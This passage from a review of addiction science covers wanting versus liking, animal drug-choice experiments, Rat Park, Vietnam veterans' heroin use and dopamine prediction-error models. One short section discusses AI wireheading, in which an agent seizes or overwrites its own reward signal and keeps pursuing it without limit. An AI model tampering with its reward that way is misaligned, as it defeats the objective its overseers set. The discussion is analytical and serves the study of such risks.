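Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a similar separation between wanting and liking in people talking to a language model. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and apparently interested in a bond with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model, from coldest to warmest, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four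 weeks. They measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by asking them each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended.

After the first conversation, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at parting grew in every group, and faster with warmer models. By the end, people who had used the warm versions also scored about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. Using a warm model for four weeks did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

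Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23.0 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. Sorting people by two noisy trends will put some of them in every category by chance, so this figure is not a rate of addiction. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. When the comparison was between warm emotional conversations and cold political ones, it was about one more for every 11.

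The trial provides some evidence that liking and attachment can move in opposite directions, but sadness is a doubtful measure of wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense. It seems closer to the distress of withdrawal, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People may also struggle to separate wanting from liking when they rate their own feelings. In *Touch Satiety*, an experiment on gentle stroking, average ratings of pleasantness and of wanting more correlated at 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Kirk and colleagues also note that the warmest version in the trial put people off, whereas a larger dose of a drug typically makes dependence worse.

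### Objections to the theory

According to the main rival to incentive sensitisation, people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but they reply that cocaine is addictive even though withdrawal from it can be fairly mild and short, and that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Defenders of the rival theory have suggested that sensitisation matters only early in addiction, and some found no sign of it in rats that had taken cocaine for six or more hours a day. Later experiments found sensitisation in such rats 30 days after the drug stopped. Tolerance had apparently been hiding it until then.

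Other researchers explain addiction as habit. Habit can explain why a smoker lights up without noticing, but people with an addiction often have to invent new ways of getting money and finding a supplier, which takes more than a routine. Self-stimulation could also be a habit, so Cole and colleagues tried to rule out a fixed one by twice moving the spout that triggered the light. The high average for mice with light-sensitive D1 neurons covers all nine days of testing, so these mice must have followed the spout when it moved.

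A more direct challenge comes from brain scans showing fewer D2 dopamine receptors in people with addictions, which suggests too little dopamine activity. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause this loss, that some studies do not find it, and that the same people often show unusually strong brain responses to drug cues. The reply is reasonable but leaves open how much each change contributes. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) accepts that drugs increase wanting but calls the theory incomplete because it gives little account of the processes that should restrain a person whose search for a drug is going badly.

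Some critics also argue that people with addictions often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge say this fits the theory, which requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking. They admit that a figure in their 1993 paper encouraged the misunderstanding by showing liking in decline. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol problems increasingly wanted alcohol, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

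The theory is rather hard to refute in people because liking may fall or stay the same, wanting may be unconscious, and tolerance may hide sensitisation for weeks. The evidence that dopamine can drive pursuit without adding to pleasure is much stronger than the evidence that sensitisation is the main cause of human addiction. A further question is how wanting relates to the prediction error that dopamine neurons seem to signal.

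### Why the distinction matters for machines

People who discuss AI have also taken up the distinction between wanting and liking. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The neuroscience of pleasure* connected its passage on pleasure electrodes with an earlier post called "Are Wireheads Happy?". The rats at the shock rod and the cocaine users at their buttons suggest that pursuit does not need pleasure, and the learning rule for artificial agents has no term for enjoyment. An agent that had learned a high value for the tile that overwrites its reward would go back to the tile whether or not it felt anything, so the risk doesn't depend on whether language models feel pleasure.

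The difference between wanting and liking also affects what a machine might do after seizing its reward. A machine that sought pleasure might stop when it had enough and leave everything else alone, but a drive without satisfaction has no such stopping point. The woman with the thalamic electrode, for example, tried to get more current than her device would give. A program's drive need not resemble hers, however. Once a standard learning agent's values have levelled off, the cues for a reward don't become more attractive with each exposure unless a programmer builds in something like sensitisation.

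## How compulsive drug use is in animals and people

Comparisons between wireheading machines and drug addicts usually assume that an addictive drug crowds out everything else. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which animals can take as much of a drug as they like. In *drug self-administration*, an animal presses a lever to receive a dose through a thin tube in a vein. In *Toxicity Associated With Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat*, Bozarth and Wise (1985) left the drug available around the clock for 30 days. By the end, 90 per cent of the rats taking cocaine and 36 per cent of those taking heroin had died.

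The cocaine rats took the drug in binges separated by brief pauses, and their health declined badly. The heroin rats gradually took more over the first two weeks, but they kept grooming themselves and kept their weight up. Self-neglect therefore can't easily explain the heroin deaths. *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a newspaper report from 1985, presented the experiment mainly as a warning about how poisonous cocaine is. Deaths in an experiment like this depend on both the drug's toxicity and how strongly it attracts the rat. A rat can't know that a dose may kill it, and it has little else to do alone in a test chamber.

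Some experiments did offer monkeys food as an alternative to cocaine. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) reports that most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even while losing a great deal of weight. In some of these experiments the food took ten times as much effort to get, but in one where the effort was equal, every monkey still chose the highest dose of cocaine over a one-gram sugar pellet.

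### Cocaine or sweet water

Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein and one that gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. Each day they tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They preferred the sweet water from the second day, and 94 per cent of them ended up preferring it overall. Rats that weren't offered sweet water came to prefer the cocaine lever to one that did nothing, which shows that the cocaine was rewarding.

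The experimenters tried to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and required more presses for both rewards. None of these changes made the rats prefer cocaine. Eleven other rats could first take cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks. Their intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day, an increase that researchers usually take as a sign of addiction. After ten days of choosing, none of them preferred cocaine either. Rats that had spent the previous hour taking cocaine also switched to saccharin once it became available.

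Saccharin has no calories, so these rats were choosing one artificial reward over another, but they showed the same preference for ordinary sugar.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals always choose the reward that raises dopamine most. *Disordered gambling* (Clark, 2014) cites measurements in which food raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens by 37 per cent, while stimulant drugs injected into a vein raised it at least fivefold. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the cells receiving the dopamine may become less responsive to very high levels, or that sweetness may also act through the brain's opioids. Cocaine also activates stress pathways, which may deter rats. By contrast, a program that compares rewards on one numerical scale is built to choose the larger one.

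*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* measured rats' preference between cocaine and sweet water by increasing the effort required for the water, up to 16 times that for cocaine, until the rats chose the two equally often. Most rats valued cocaine less than the sweet water. Clark puts the minority that choose cocaine at about 10 per cent of rodents.

These experiments limit how much cocaine a rat can take. Lenoir's rats were offered a single dose at each choice, with ten minutes between choices, and took about three doses in a session. Rats with free access take about 30 in the same time. The rats in the choice experiments are therefore in a different position from a person in the middle of a binge. The review *Sugar addiction* also concludes that rodents are less motivated by sugar than by cocaine or heroin, based partly on how hard they will work for each. The monkeys' choices leave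 open the possibility that primates are more susceptible to cocaine than rats are.

Even in rats, heroin gives a different result from cocaine. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* describes rats that had access to heroin for six to nine hours a day for several weeks, then chose between heroin and saccharin. The share preferring heroin rose with past consumption, from 11 per cent to 51 per cent among the heaviest users. With cocaine, the share stayed at around 15 per cent regardless of past consumption. This is fairly strong evidence that heavy use of some drugs can itself weaken the preference for other rewards, although about half of the heaviest heroin users still did not prefer the drug.

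### Company instead of a drug

Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and time with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, whatever the dose and however long they had gone without the drug, even if they had scored high on a test of addiction-like behaviour. They took more of the drug when the experimenters delayed the company or punished them for choosing it. *What does a dollar mean to you?* (2025), a paper on addiction treatment, describes the same pattern with cocaine. Every rat chose company every time unless it came with a substantial delay or a punishment.

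The delay matters because many alternatives to drugs in human life, such as a job or a family's trust, take much longer to become rewarding than a visit from another rat. An experiment with an immediate alternative may therefore make drugs look easier to resist than they are.

In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026), experimenters trained rats to take cocaine or heroin for ten days and later found that contact with young rats stopped the drug-trained rats from seeking the drug again. Rats would also stimulate themselves to activate the neurons that had responded to the young rats. Social contact therefore seems to compete with drugs partly through the same dopamine system.

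Company can protect against drug use, but El Rawas and Venniro (2022), in *The Double Facets of Social Behavior in Drug Addiction*, point out that peer pressure and social stress can increase it. *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?* describes an experiment in which a rat took more cocaine when its companion could take it too, and less when the companion could not.

### Rat Park

The best-known experiments on how surroundings affect animals' drug use are those of Bruce Alexander, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University. In the late 1970s, he and his colleagues kept some rats alone in small cages and housed others, of both sexes, together in Rat Park, an enclosure of 8.8 square metres with sawdust, boxes and a climbing pole. Both groups could drink water or a morphine solution. Gage and Sumnall, in *Rat Park*, review the three main studies, in which the isolated rats generally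 drank more morphine than the colony rats.

In the last of these studies, *Effect of early and later colony housing on oral ingestion of morphine* (1981), the experimenters raised rats in one kind of housing and moved half of them to the other at 65 days old. Rats living in the colony during the test drank less morphine. They drank no less of several drug-free sweet or bitter-sweet solutions, so a general dislike of such drinks does not explain the difference.

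The rats in Rat Park did drink some morphine, although popular accounts often claim they refused it altogether. During a period of the 1978 study when morphine solution was the only drink, they drank more of it than the isolated rats, an average of 18.6 milligrams each compared with 13.3. Gage and Sumnall point out that only two isolated females survived to the end of that study, and that the researchers measured drinking differently in the two kinds of housing. An undetected leak from the isolated rats' bottles could have created a difference between the groups.

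In *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption*, Petrie (1996) repeated the comparison twice with 20 rats in each kind of housing. In the first experiment, a computer weighed what each colony rat drank. The colony rats drank slightly more than the isolated rats at the highest concentration of morphine, and there was no reliable difference at the other three. In the second experiment, Petrie weighed the containers instead. The isolated rats drank more at three of the four concentrations, but they also drank more than twice as much of a bitter-sweet solution with no morphine. Petrie could not run a statistical test because there was no way to tell how much each colony rat had drunk.

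Petrie's colony rats drank about as much morphine as Alexander's, but Petrie's isolated rats drank much less than Alexander's isolated rats. The supplier changed its breeding stock in November 1979, after Alexander's team finished their last experiment, so Petrie suspected that a genetic change explained the difference. If that is right, the effect of isolation depends on the strain of rat.

Drinking is also a poor test of a drug's appeal, because morphine tastes bitter and a dominant rat can block the spout. Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989), in *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine*, avoided both problems by giving the drugs through a tube in a vein. Some rats lived alone and others in groups of ten. They tested each rat alone, because cage-mates would have gnawed the tubing, for two hours a day, five days a week, over five weeks. The table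 shows the share of rats that took more injections than was typical for rats receiving only salt water.

| Drug | Housing | First week | Fifth week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | Alone | 63% | 91% |
| Heroin | Group | 35% | 82% |
| Cocaine | Alone | 50% | 70% |
| Cocaine | Group | 50% | 64% |

Bozarth and colleagues found that living in a group delayed rats' heroin use but didn't prevent it, and made no clear difference to their cocaine use. Gage and Sumnall describe this experiment as support for Rat Park and say that isolated rats learned to take cocaine more readily, but the delay appeared only with heroin. *Incubation of Oxycodone Craving Following Adult-Onset and Adolescent-Onset Oxycodone Self-Administration* later found that group housing did not change how much oxycodone rats took. However, among rats that had started as adolescents, those housed in groups sought the drug less after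 15 days without it.

The contrast with Venniro's experiments suggests that the choices an animal has when it takes a drug matter more than how it lives the rest of the time. Bozarth's group-housed rats had company in their home cage but were alone in the test chamber. *From concepts to treatment* (2022), a dialogue between an animal researcher and a doctor, argues that most animal experiments offer no alternative to the drug, so heavy use may simply reflect a lack of choice. The mice that kept stimulating their dopamine neurons despite shocks also had no other reward to work for in those sessions. The animal researcher in the dialogue sees no satisfactory evidence that any animal has completely lost control over its drug use.

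According to *“A Walk on the Wild Side” of Addiction* (2019), Alexander's team thought it more likely that their rats avoided morphine because it would have caused them trouble with the others in the colony than just because life there was good. Nobody has confirmed this explanation.

### American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

In 1971, two US congressmen returned from Vietnam and claimed that 10 to 15 per cent of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's administration began testing soldiers' urine before they flew home, and those who tested positive had to stay two more weeks for detoxification. The administration also commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes her findings.

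Robins drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971 and a second sample of 450 who had tested positive. Her team interviewed 95 per cent of them 8 to 12 months later and checked their answers against new urine tests. In the random sample, 34 per cent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 per cent had used enough opiates to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. During their first months at home, 10 per cent used heroin and just under 1 per cent became addicted again, or roughly one in twenty of the men who had been dependent.

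Many people refused to believe this, because more than 90 per cent of heroin addicts treated in the United States went back to heroin within a year. But that figure counts people who used heroin again, while Robins's counts people who became addicted again. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* reports that, of 281 men in Robins's work who considered themselves addicted in Vietnam, 39 per cent said they had taken no narcotics in the three years after returning. The other 61 per cent had presumably taken some, so going back to opiates was common even though going back to addiction was rare.

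Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to find where they lived, but it was much weaker and more expensive than in Vietnam. There, about $6 a day bought heroin that was 90 per cent pure, and two-thirds of users smoked it. At home, a $20 bag was about 10 per cent pure, which made injecting the most efficient way to take it. The veterans also said they feared addiction, arrest and the disapproval of family and friends. Those who had used opiates before the war and had injected heroin in Vietnam were the most likely to become addicted again.

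The heroin figures overstate how fully the soldiers recovered. Three years after returning, more than a third had serious problems with alcohol, especially those who had used heroin in Vietnam. Hall and Weier think that some heavy drinkers had switched to heroin in Vietnam, where alcohol was harder to get, and went back to drinking at home. The few who became addicted to heroin again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other American addicts. Robins's work is good evidence that many people can stop when their circumstances change, but weaker evidence about those who remain dependent when heroin is expensive, weak and illegal.

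### How many people become dependent, and how many recover

Most people who try an addictive drug do not become dependent on it, though nicotine is an exception. Two 2011 papers by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, *Probability and Predictors of Transition from First Use to Dependence* and *Probability and Predictors of Remission from Life-time Dependence*, use a large American survey to estimate the lifetime probabilities of dependence and remission. The last column gives the time it took half of dependent people to recover.

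| Drug | Users who become dependent | Dependent people who recover | Years for half to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 83.7% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 90.6% | 14 |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 99.2% | 5 |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 97.2% | 6 |

"Recovery" here means no longer meeting the criteria for dependence, so it can include people who still use the drug. Household surveys also miss many people who are homeless or in prison, and everyone who has died, so the recovery rates are probably too high. Even so, they are much higher than they would be if drugs permanently took over the people who became dependent on them. Most people would not expect the drug with the highest rate of dependence and the slowest recovery to be the one that produces the strongest pleasure.

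Older studies of people treated for opioid addiction are less encouraging. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* cites one follow-up in Puerto Rico in which 19 per cent of 108 former patients had been abstinent for at least three years. In another, 40 per cent of 100 patients had been abstinent that long when followed up 20 years after hospital treatment. People who reach hospital tend to have more severe addictions than people in a household survey, which helps explain the gap.

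Treatment provides a more direct test of whether drug use responds to other rewards. In *contingency management*, a clinic pays patients for urine tests that show no drug. *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (Higgins, Budney and colleagues, 1994) reports a trial in which 40 people dependent on cocaine received counselling and half of them, chosen at random, were also offered vouchers. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The longest continuous period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group. Vouchers for ordinary goods could therefore compete with cocaine for many patients, but even with vouchers, that period averaged less than half of the programme.

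### Disease or choice

The best-known statement of the disease view of addiction is *Addiction Is a Brain Disease, and It Matters* (1997) by Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. Leshner argued that people start taking drugs voluntarily, but that prolonged use changes the brain until the behaviour becomes compulsive. In *Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, Volkow, Koob and McLellan (2016) describe how these changes weaken the effect of ordinary rewards, strengthen the craving that drug cues trigger, and impair the frontal regions that support self-control. They accept that only a minority of users become addicted, and compare this to other diseases, which also affect only some of the people exposed to the risks.

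The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that drug use remains voluntary, even when it is self-destructive. He relies heavily on surveys that found most addicts quit, often without treatment and for everyday reasons such as money or family. To explain why anyone would choose an addiction, he distinguishes between deciding whether to use a drug one occasion at a time and choosing a way of life.

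In a hypothetical example, an evening with a drug is worth 10 to someone who has not taken it lately, and an evening without it is worth 8. After a month of daily use, tolerance and neglect of everything else have reduced these values to 5 and 3. The drug is still better by 2 on any given evening, so a person who decides one evening at a time will keep taking it and get 5 an evening, instead of the 8 they would get by staying abstinent. This pattern looks like compulsion even though none of the choices requires an irresistible urge.

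Heyman's account explains why price, family disapproval and vouchers affect drug use, and why so many people quit as they take on adult responsibilities. The disease view better explains why people who have decided to quit for good, and who understand the consequences of using, relapse after encountering a drug cue. It also fits the cases of Parkinson's patients whose compulsions began with their dopamine medication.

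Hall and Weier note that both sides cite the Vietnam study. On the choice view, soldiers quit because heroin cost more and mattered less at home. A supporter of the disease view can reply that going home removed the cues that triggered craving. In *Addiction as a Brain Disease Revised*, Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) add that high recovery rates partly reflect a broad diagnosis that includes many mild cases, and that a condition can be a disease even if people often recover from it.

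The two views are largely compatible, since a lasting change in the brain could raise the value of a drug without removing the ability to choose something else. Work from 2025 and 2026 draws on both. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* examines the neurons behind each option in a choice between rewards. *What does a dollar mean to you?* hypothesizes that contingency management might work better if it combined payments with personally meaningful rewards, such as social connection. Researchers still dispute how many people with severe addictions would stop if they had a good alternative, and how soon they would need to see its benefits.

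## Dopamine as a teaching signal and the computational model of addiction

A drug could sustain addiction by distorting what the brain learns from each dose, even if the dose brings no more pleasure than before. The best-known theory of this kind builds on recordings from the dopamine neurons of macaque monkeys by the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how more than a decade of these recordings led to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposing that the neurons signal the reward prediction error, δ.

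### Expected, unexpected and missing juice

The monkeys received small amounts of fruit juice. When the juice came without warning, most of the dopamine neurons fired a brief burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue always came before the juice, the burst followed the cue, and the juice itself caused no change in firing. If the cue came but the juice did not, the neurons fired less. In a learning program, δ follows the same pattern.

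Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons behaved like this. The burst lasts only one or two tenths of a second, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. The drop in firing is probably a cruder signal than the burst. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* that these neurons fire only about four times a second at rest. A silent neuron can't fire any less, so it is unclear how their firing could signal the difference between a missed drop of juice and something much worse.

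A stricter test uses *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. A rat first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same food. The rat learns little or nothing about the light, even though the light now precedes food as reliably as the tone does. This makes sense if learning depends on prediction error, because the tone already predicts the food and no error remains to drive learning about the light. If animals simply linked events that happen close together, the rat would learn about the light as well.

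Dopamine neurons also pass this test. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a blocked cue appears alone and no reward follows, the neurons do not pause, because the monkey had no reason to expect one. When a reward does follow, they fire a burst.

### Creating the error artificially

Recordings can't show that dopamine bursts cause learning, since the bursts might only accompany it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* notes that nearly all the evidence was correlational until experimenters could control dopamine neurons with light. Many of the early light experiments stimulated the neurons for far longer than a natural burst lasts, so they didn't show whether a burst of natural length could cause learning. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, imitated the natural burst with a brief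 pulse of light and found that this was enough to make mice repeat an action.

Steinberg and colleagues (2013) applied the same method to blocking in rats. They trained the rats to expect a reward after one cue, then added a second cue that the rats would normally have ignored. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the second cue. The reward was no better than before, so the artificial burst seems to have replaced the surprise that normally drives learning. In other experiments, briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the opposite effect, influencing learning much as a disappointing outcome does.

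Stauffer, Lak and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, extended this work to monkeys. Using a pair of viruses, they made about half of the dopamine neurons near the injections sensitive to light, and 37 per cent of those they counted overall. Two monkeys then chose between pairs of unfamiliar pictures. Both pictures brought the same amount of juice, but one also brought flashes of light in the midbrain. The monkeys chose at random at first, but after about ten trials they came to prefer the picture with the added light. Light on the untreated side of the brain had no effect, so warmth from the light can't explain the preference. In one monkey, six of eight neurons also responded more strongly to the picture that predicted the light, so the artificial burst had trained the neurons' own responses.

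These experiments show that a burst of dopamine can cause learning, but not whether the burst adds to the reward R or directly to the prediction error δ. A burst that added to R would also make the monkeys prefer the picture, and an unexpectedly large reward is known to undo blocking. Only long training can distinguish the two possibilities, because an animal can learn to expect a larger R but not a boost to δ that returns in full every time. Stauffer and colleagues used new pictures in each session, so the monkeys had little time to show whether the value of the light would level off.

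### Redish's model

David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, built a theory of addiction on the possibility that the boost never goes away. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), starts from the fact that cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not anything surprising has happened. If dopamine carries δ, the brain will learn from every dose as though it had been better than expected. His equation for the prediction error after a dose is:

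δ = max(γ(R + V(next)) − V(now) + D, D)

D is the dopamine surge the drug causes, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets. The longer quantity is the ordinary prediction error plus D. (Redish discounts the reward as well as the next state's value, to allow for the wait before both.) The other is D alone, so the error after a dose is never smaller than D, however much value the brain has already assigned to taking the drug.

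Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of R = 1 and a surge of D = 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no discounting and no later reward. On the first dose, the value starts at 0 and δ is 1.5, so the value rises to 0.15. The table compares the drug with a natural reward of 1.5, which equals the drug's R and D combined.

| Dose or reward | δ for drug | Value of drug | δ for natural reward | Value of natural reward |
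|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.98 | 0.01 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.48 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 50.48 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The two are identical for the first 11 doses. After that, the floor applies and every further dose adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the drug's value, without limit. A natural reward of 100 would at first be worth far more than the drug, but the drug's value would overtake it after about 2,000 doses.

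The value grows without limit because of the floor. If the equation only added D to the ordinary error, the value would stop growing at R + D = 1.5, where δ would be zero, and the drug would be no different from a large natural reward. The model therefore depends on the assumption that the brain can never learn to offset the dopamine cocaine releases, which doesn't follow from the fact that cocaine releases it directly.

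The floor also has an implausible consequence for punishment. If a dose came with a shock worth −10, the ordinary error would be strongly negative, but δ would still be 0.5 and the drug's value would go up. In the foot-shock experiments, at least half of the mice stimulated their dopamine neurons less when the light came with shocks. A shock can evidently outweigh an artificial dopamine burst in many animals, at least when light causes the burst.

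### What the model explains

In his simulations, Redish used a much smaller surge, with D = 0.025 and R = 1. The simulated agent chose between the drug and another reward. It took the drug less often when the other reward was larger, but more often as it gained experience with the drug. Redish uses these results to explain why vouchers succeed in treating cocaine dependence but fail with some patients. He also predicts that vouchers will work best early, before the drug's value has grown too large.

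When Redish raised the cost of rewards, the simulated agent pursued natural rewards less and took less of the drug, but its drug use fell only about half as steeply. Smokers and drug users also cut back when prices rise, though by less than people usually do with other goods. The model predicts that they will become less sensitive to price the longer they use the drug. The economic theory of *rational addiction*, in which users weigh present and future benefits and choose the best course, instead predicts that demand for drugs will respond to price much as demand for other goods does.

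In the model, people go from casual use to addiction because the ordinary reward R makes the drug attractive at first, and D then slowly adds value. The brain's response to the drug doesn't have to grow, whereas in Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory it does. Redish suggests that value in his model corresponds to wanting in theirs, and that the prediction error is the signal that teaches it. If so, wanting can increase without a change in liking. But a learned value changes only with experience, whereas some Parkinson's patients crave their medicine more just after taking it. Dopamine may therefore affect wanting immediately as well as through learning.

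Redish also predicted that an experienced user's brain would release dopamine twice, once at a cue for the drug and again when the drug arrives. A natural reward would trigger release only at the cue. He cites an experiment in which rats that had learned to associate a sound and light with cocaine released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at both points. Clark describes the evidence from people as less clear.

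The choice experiments are a more serious problem for the model. It assumes that a drug's value grows with use, so rats with a long history of cocaine should increasingly choose it. Lenoir's rats took more and more cocaine over three weeks, but all of them still preferred sweet water. Heavy use did shift rats' choices towards heroin, although heroin seems to raise dopamine less than cocaine does. Clark gives an increase of 150 to 300 per cent for heroin, compared with at least fivefold for stimulants. If a larger dopamine surge made a drug's value grow faster, cocaine should have produced the bigger shift.

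Part of the explanation may be that heroin depends less on dopamine. *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* describes dopamine's role as well established for cocaine and amphetamine but reports very little evidence for it with some other drugs. Redish acknowledges that drugs have other effects too and does not claim that dopamine alone makes them addictive.

### Does cocaine prevent blocking?

Blocking is a sharper test of the floor on δ. If an animal already knows that a tone predicts food, a light added to the tone gains no value because δ is zero. With a drug, δ is never less than D, so the light should gain value every time it appears with the tone and the drug. Redish concluded that blocking should not occur with cocaine and other addictive drugs.

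Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this prediction in rats and found that blocking did occur, since rats that had already learned one cue for cocaine learned less about a second cue added later. This would be expected if the rats had come to expect the cocaine, and it is hard to reconcile with a large error signal that returns in full with every dose.

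The result is less damaging if D is small. Suppose an experimenter presents the tone and light together 20 times, the animal's expectation is the sum of the two cues' values, and each cue's learning rate is 0.1. Redish's equation then gives the following values for the light.

| Reward | Value of light if tone was trained first | Value of light if tone was not trained first |
|---|---|---|
| Food, R = 1 | 0 | 0.49 |
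| Drug, R = 1 and D = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Drug, R = 1 and D = 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

With the large surge, earlier training on the tone makes so little difference that an experimenter would see hardly any blocking. With the small surge that Redish used in his simulations, the light gains only a tenth as much value if the rat has learned about the tone first, which most experimenters would call blocking. This happens because animals can still learn to expect the ordinary reward R, which accounts for most of the learning the drug produces when the surge is small.

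Panlilio's experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large permanent error than against a small one. But a small error also makes a weaker theory of addiction. If the surge added 0.0025 per dose, it would take 400 doses to add as much value as one ordinary reward. A heavy user could easily take that many, so the theory is still possible, but an experiment would have to pair the two cues with the drug hundreds of times to detect the growth in value.

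### Models in which the value levels off

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value really grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. He tried a version in which each dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective. In the worked example, the extra 0.05 from each dose would then shrink by 1 per cent each time, and the drug could add no more than 5 in total. Redish found that the simulated agent behaved much as before. The model's important features therefore require only that the value keep growing for a long time, not that it become infinite.

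Dezfouli and colleagues proposed a different limit, which Metin and Sengor (2012) describe in *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts*, a paper on modelling nicotine addiction. In this model, the brain subtracts a baseline from each reward, normally the average reward it has been getting. Long-term drug use raises the baseline, so the error after a dose eventually falls to zero and the drug's value stops growing. The higher baseline would also make food, company and money seem disappointing, which fits the observation that people with addictions often lose interest in other things.

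*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) divides decision-making into levels, from abstract plans at the top to detailed movements at the bottom. Each level learns partly from the value assigned by the level above. Keramati and Gutkin base this on connections that run from the lower striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, to an upper part involved in habits. A drug adds D to the error each time the signal passes down a level, so the excess builds up towards the bottom.

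In their simulation, every level learned a value of 10 for a natural reward of 10. For a drug with the same reward and D = 2, the lower levels learned a much higher value than the top. After 150 trials, Keramati and Gutkin added a punishment of 16 to both. The top levels then gave drug-seeking a negative value, while the bottom levels still gave it a positive one. For example, if the top level gives the drug a value of 10 and each of four levels below it adds 2, the value at the bottom is 18. Subtracting 16 leaves −6 at the top and +2 at the bottom.

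An agent like this can judge a drug to be a bad choice and take it anyway, like the cocaine users who called both buttons worthless but kept pressing the one for cocaine. The model also allows blocking, presumably because D adds to the error at each level without setting a minimum, so learning can eventually stop. Its weakness is that it puts the strongest bias at the level of detailed movements. A person who spends the day finding money and a dealer is making plans, which a bias in well-practised movements does little to explain.

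Keramati and Gutkin's other account treats reward as *homeostatic*, meaning an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to a set point. Suppose the set point for some internal quantity is 10 and the current level is 4. A dose that raises the level by 3 halves the gap and is worth 3. The same dose at a level of 10 would overshoot and be worth −3. An animal that learns this way should take a drug until it reaches the set point and then wait for the level to fall. Use can escalate if repeated doses move the set point, a process Metin and Sengor call *allostasis*.

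The way animals take stimulants gives some support to the homeostatic account. *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* reports that rats given a low dose of a dopamine-blocking drug press more for cocaine or amphetamine, as if to make up for the weaker effect. An animal that simply wanted more of whatever had the highest value would have no obvious reason to press more when the reward got worse. Redish lists this regulation of drug levels among the things his model leaves out. The homeostatic account also fits the mice that kept their rate of light stimulation roughly constant when each stimulation required more presses.

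### Habit and planning

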